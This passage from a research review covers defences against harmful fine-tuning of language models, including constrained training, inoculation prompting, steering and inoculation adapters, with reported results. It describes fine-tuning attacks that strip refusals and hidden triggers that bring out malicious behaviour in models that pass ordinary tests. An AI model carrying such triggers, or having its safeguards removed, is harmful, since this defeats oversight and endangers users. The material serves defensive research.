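| Database queries | Task score | 99.1 → 98.5 | 99.2 → 98.6 |
| School mathematics | Task score | 41.7 → 37.4 | 63.3 → 63.6 |

After constrained training on the benign datasets, neither model gave harmful answers more than 3.2% of the time. Task scores were only slightly lower than with unconstrained training, except for Llama-2 on mathematics. Its score started at 25.5, and constrained training kept about 73% of the improvement from unconstrained training.

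This protects against harmful examples far better than the same team's method of deepening the model's safety in advance. But Qi and colleagues warn that attackers may find ways around the constraint. One possible weakness is that it leaves later tokens almost free to change, and Lyu and colleagues found that an answer can begin as a refusal and still turn harmful later.

### Learning one trait without another

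A single dataset can teach a model both something useful and something harmful. For example, a company might want a model to adopt the style of its old customer emails but not the bad advice in them. If every email contains bad advice, removing the bad examples would leave nothing to train on.

Inoculation prompting deals with this by asking the model for the unwanted trait during training. *Inoculation Prompting* gives an example where all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. The trainer adds an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, then leaves it out after training. The trained model writes in capitals, but in English. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the weights less in that direction. A related method, preventative steering, pushes the model towards the unwanted trait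 during training by adding a vector to its internal state, and removes the vector afterwards.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested how selective these two methods are. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers written entirely in capitals. The capitals stood for a harmless style that the trainer wants to keep. An automated judge scored the malice of the trained model's answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted the share of letters that were capitals.

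| Defence during training | Malice | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts, one picked at random each time | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Three prompts, one picked at random each time | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

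At the settings Grant and colleagues used for their main comparison, both methods cut malice by about two thirds and kept between half and three fifths of the capitals. They had chosen those settings to keep at least half of the style on a separate set of questions, which partly explains the share kept. The strongest settings removed nearly all the malice and nearly all the wanted style. A model whose output is 2.4% capitals has learned essentially none of the style, because ordinary English is a few per cent capitals anyway.

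Steering reduced the malice more than the capitals, though. At strength 1.5, it halved the malice and kept about four fifths of the capitals. At strength 1, it removed a third of the malice with almost no loss of capitals.

The defence affected the speed of learning more than the final result. Without a defence, the model learned the capitals fully after one pass through the data. With three inoculation prompts, it reached only 9% of that level after one pass and 51% after three passes. A customer who pays for each pass would notice the slowdown, and a study that reported only the final result would understate it.

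Grant and colleagues also examined how the defences affect the gradient. Ordinary training on the malicious data pushed the model's internal state towards malice. Steering reversed this push, and the prompts nearly eliminated it. When the team forced the push to point away from malice throughout one pass, with no other defence, the malice score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. But removing the push along that direction left the score at 89.6, so the model evidently had other ways to learn the trait, as in the earlier experiments where it learned despite frozen weights.

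### Supplying the unwanted trait as an adapter

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights, trained only on examples of the unwanted trait. They kept this adapter attached and frozen while a second adapter learned from the mixed data, then discarded the first. They tested the method in nine settings, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The wanted traits included answering in French and citing academic sources, and the unwanted ones included flattery, hate speech and a general turn to harmful behaviour.

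To express how much wanted learning each method kept, they used

share kept = (score after the method − score before training) / (score after training on clean data − score before training)

This is a sensible measure of trainability because it compares each model with a model that learned the useful trait from data without the harmful trait.

The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than steering or inoculation prompting did. A second version, which learns when to turn the frozen adapter down, kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. A third version, which also adjusts the adapter that is learning, kept about as much of the wanted trait as training with no defence and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as steering. The confidence intervals for these averages were wide, so the ranking is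 tentative. On average, the third version comes close to a large drop in harmful learning with little or no drop in useful learning, which the identity claim rules out.

In one experiment, Riché and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher, which the model could not use beforehand. With any of the three adapters, the model began answering in plain French but did not reliably learn the cipher, even though that training included no unciphered French. Inoculation prompting failed because a prompt can't elicit an ability that the model lacks. The test was not very demanding, however, because the model already knew French and learned the cipher poorly even without a defence.

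The versions that kept more of the wanted trait also left more hidden triggers, which are prompts that bring out the unwanted trait in a model that behaves well in ordinary tests. After inoculation prompting, a prompt may do this if it resembles the one used in training, even if it forbids the trait. Riché and colleagues found no hidden triggers with the basic adapter. They found a few weak ones with the second version and clear ones with the third, in two of the three settings they checked, but inoculation prompting produced the strongest.

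Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trace the problem to using one fixed prompt. Whatever the model learns alongside that prompt, including the wanted trait, can become tied to it. Varying the wording restored the wanted trait but also let through more of the unwanted one. Some of the apparent selectivity of inoculation prompting may therefore reflect which prompts bring out a trait rather than whether the model has learned it.

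### Who chooses the procedure

In the constrained-training experiment, every run started from the same Llama-2 weights. Training on 100 harmful examples removed most of the model's refusals under one procedure and barely weakened them under the other, while scores on useful tasks were similar under both. So how easily safety can be undone, the sense of "shallow" that matters most to an attacker, can't depend on the weights alone. The weights still matter, because in Rosati and colleagues' rewritten models the speed of learning changed with the weights while the outputs and the training procedure stayed the same. The trade-off between safety and adaptability therefore depends on both the model and the procedure that trains it.

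The provider of a hosted model chooses the fine-tuning procedure, so the relevant figures are those measured under that procedure. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use any procedure, and can alter the weights before they start. If they want to remove refusals, they have no reason to use a constrained loss or an inoculation adapter. The relevant figure for an open-weight model is therefore the effort required by the easiest attack that anyone can find. A better fine-tuning procedure does not increase that effort. Filtering might, because the attacker has to find the missing material elsewhere, but the October reply cast doubt on how much.

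Provider-run training has its own drawbacks. Inoculation requires the provider to know which trait to block, and a malicious customer won't say. The constrained loss avoids that problem, but it applies the same limit to every customer, including one whose task needs unusual openings. Customers also give up control over the training. They can't use a method that the provider doesn't offer, such as reinforcement learning with their own reward, even if their task calls for it and the model would learn quickly.
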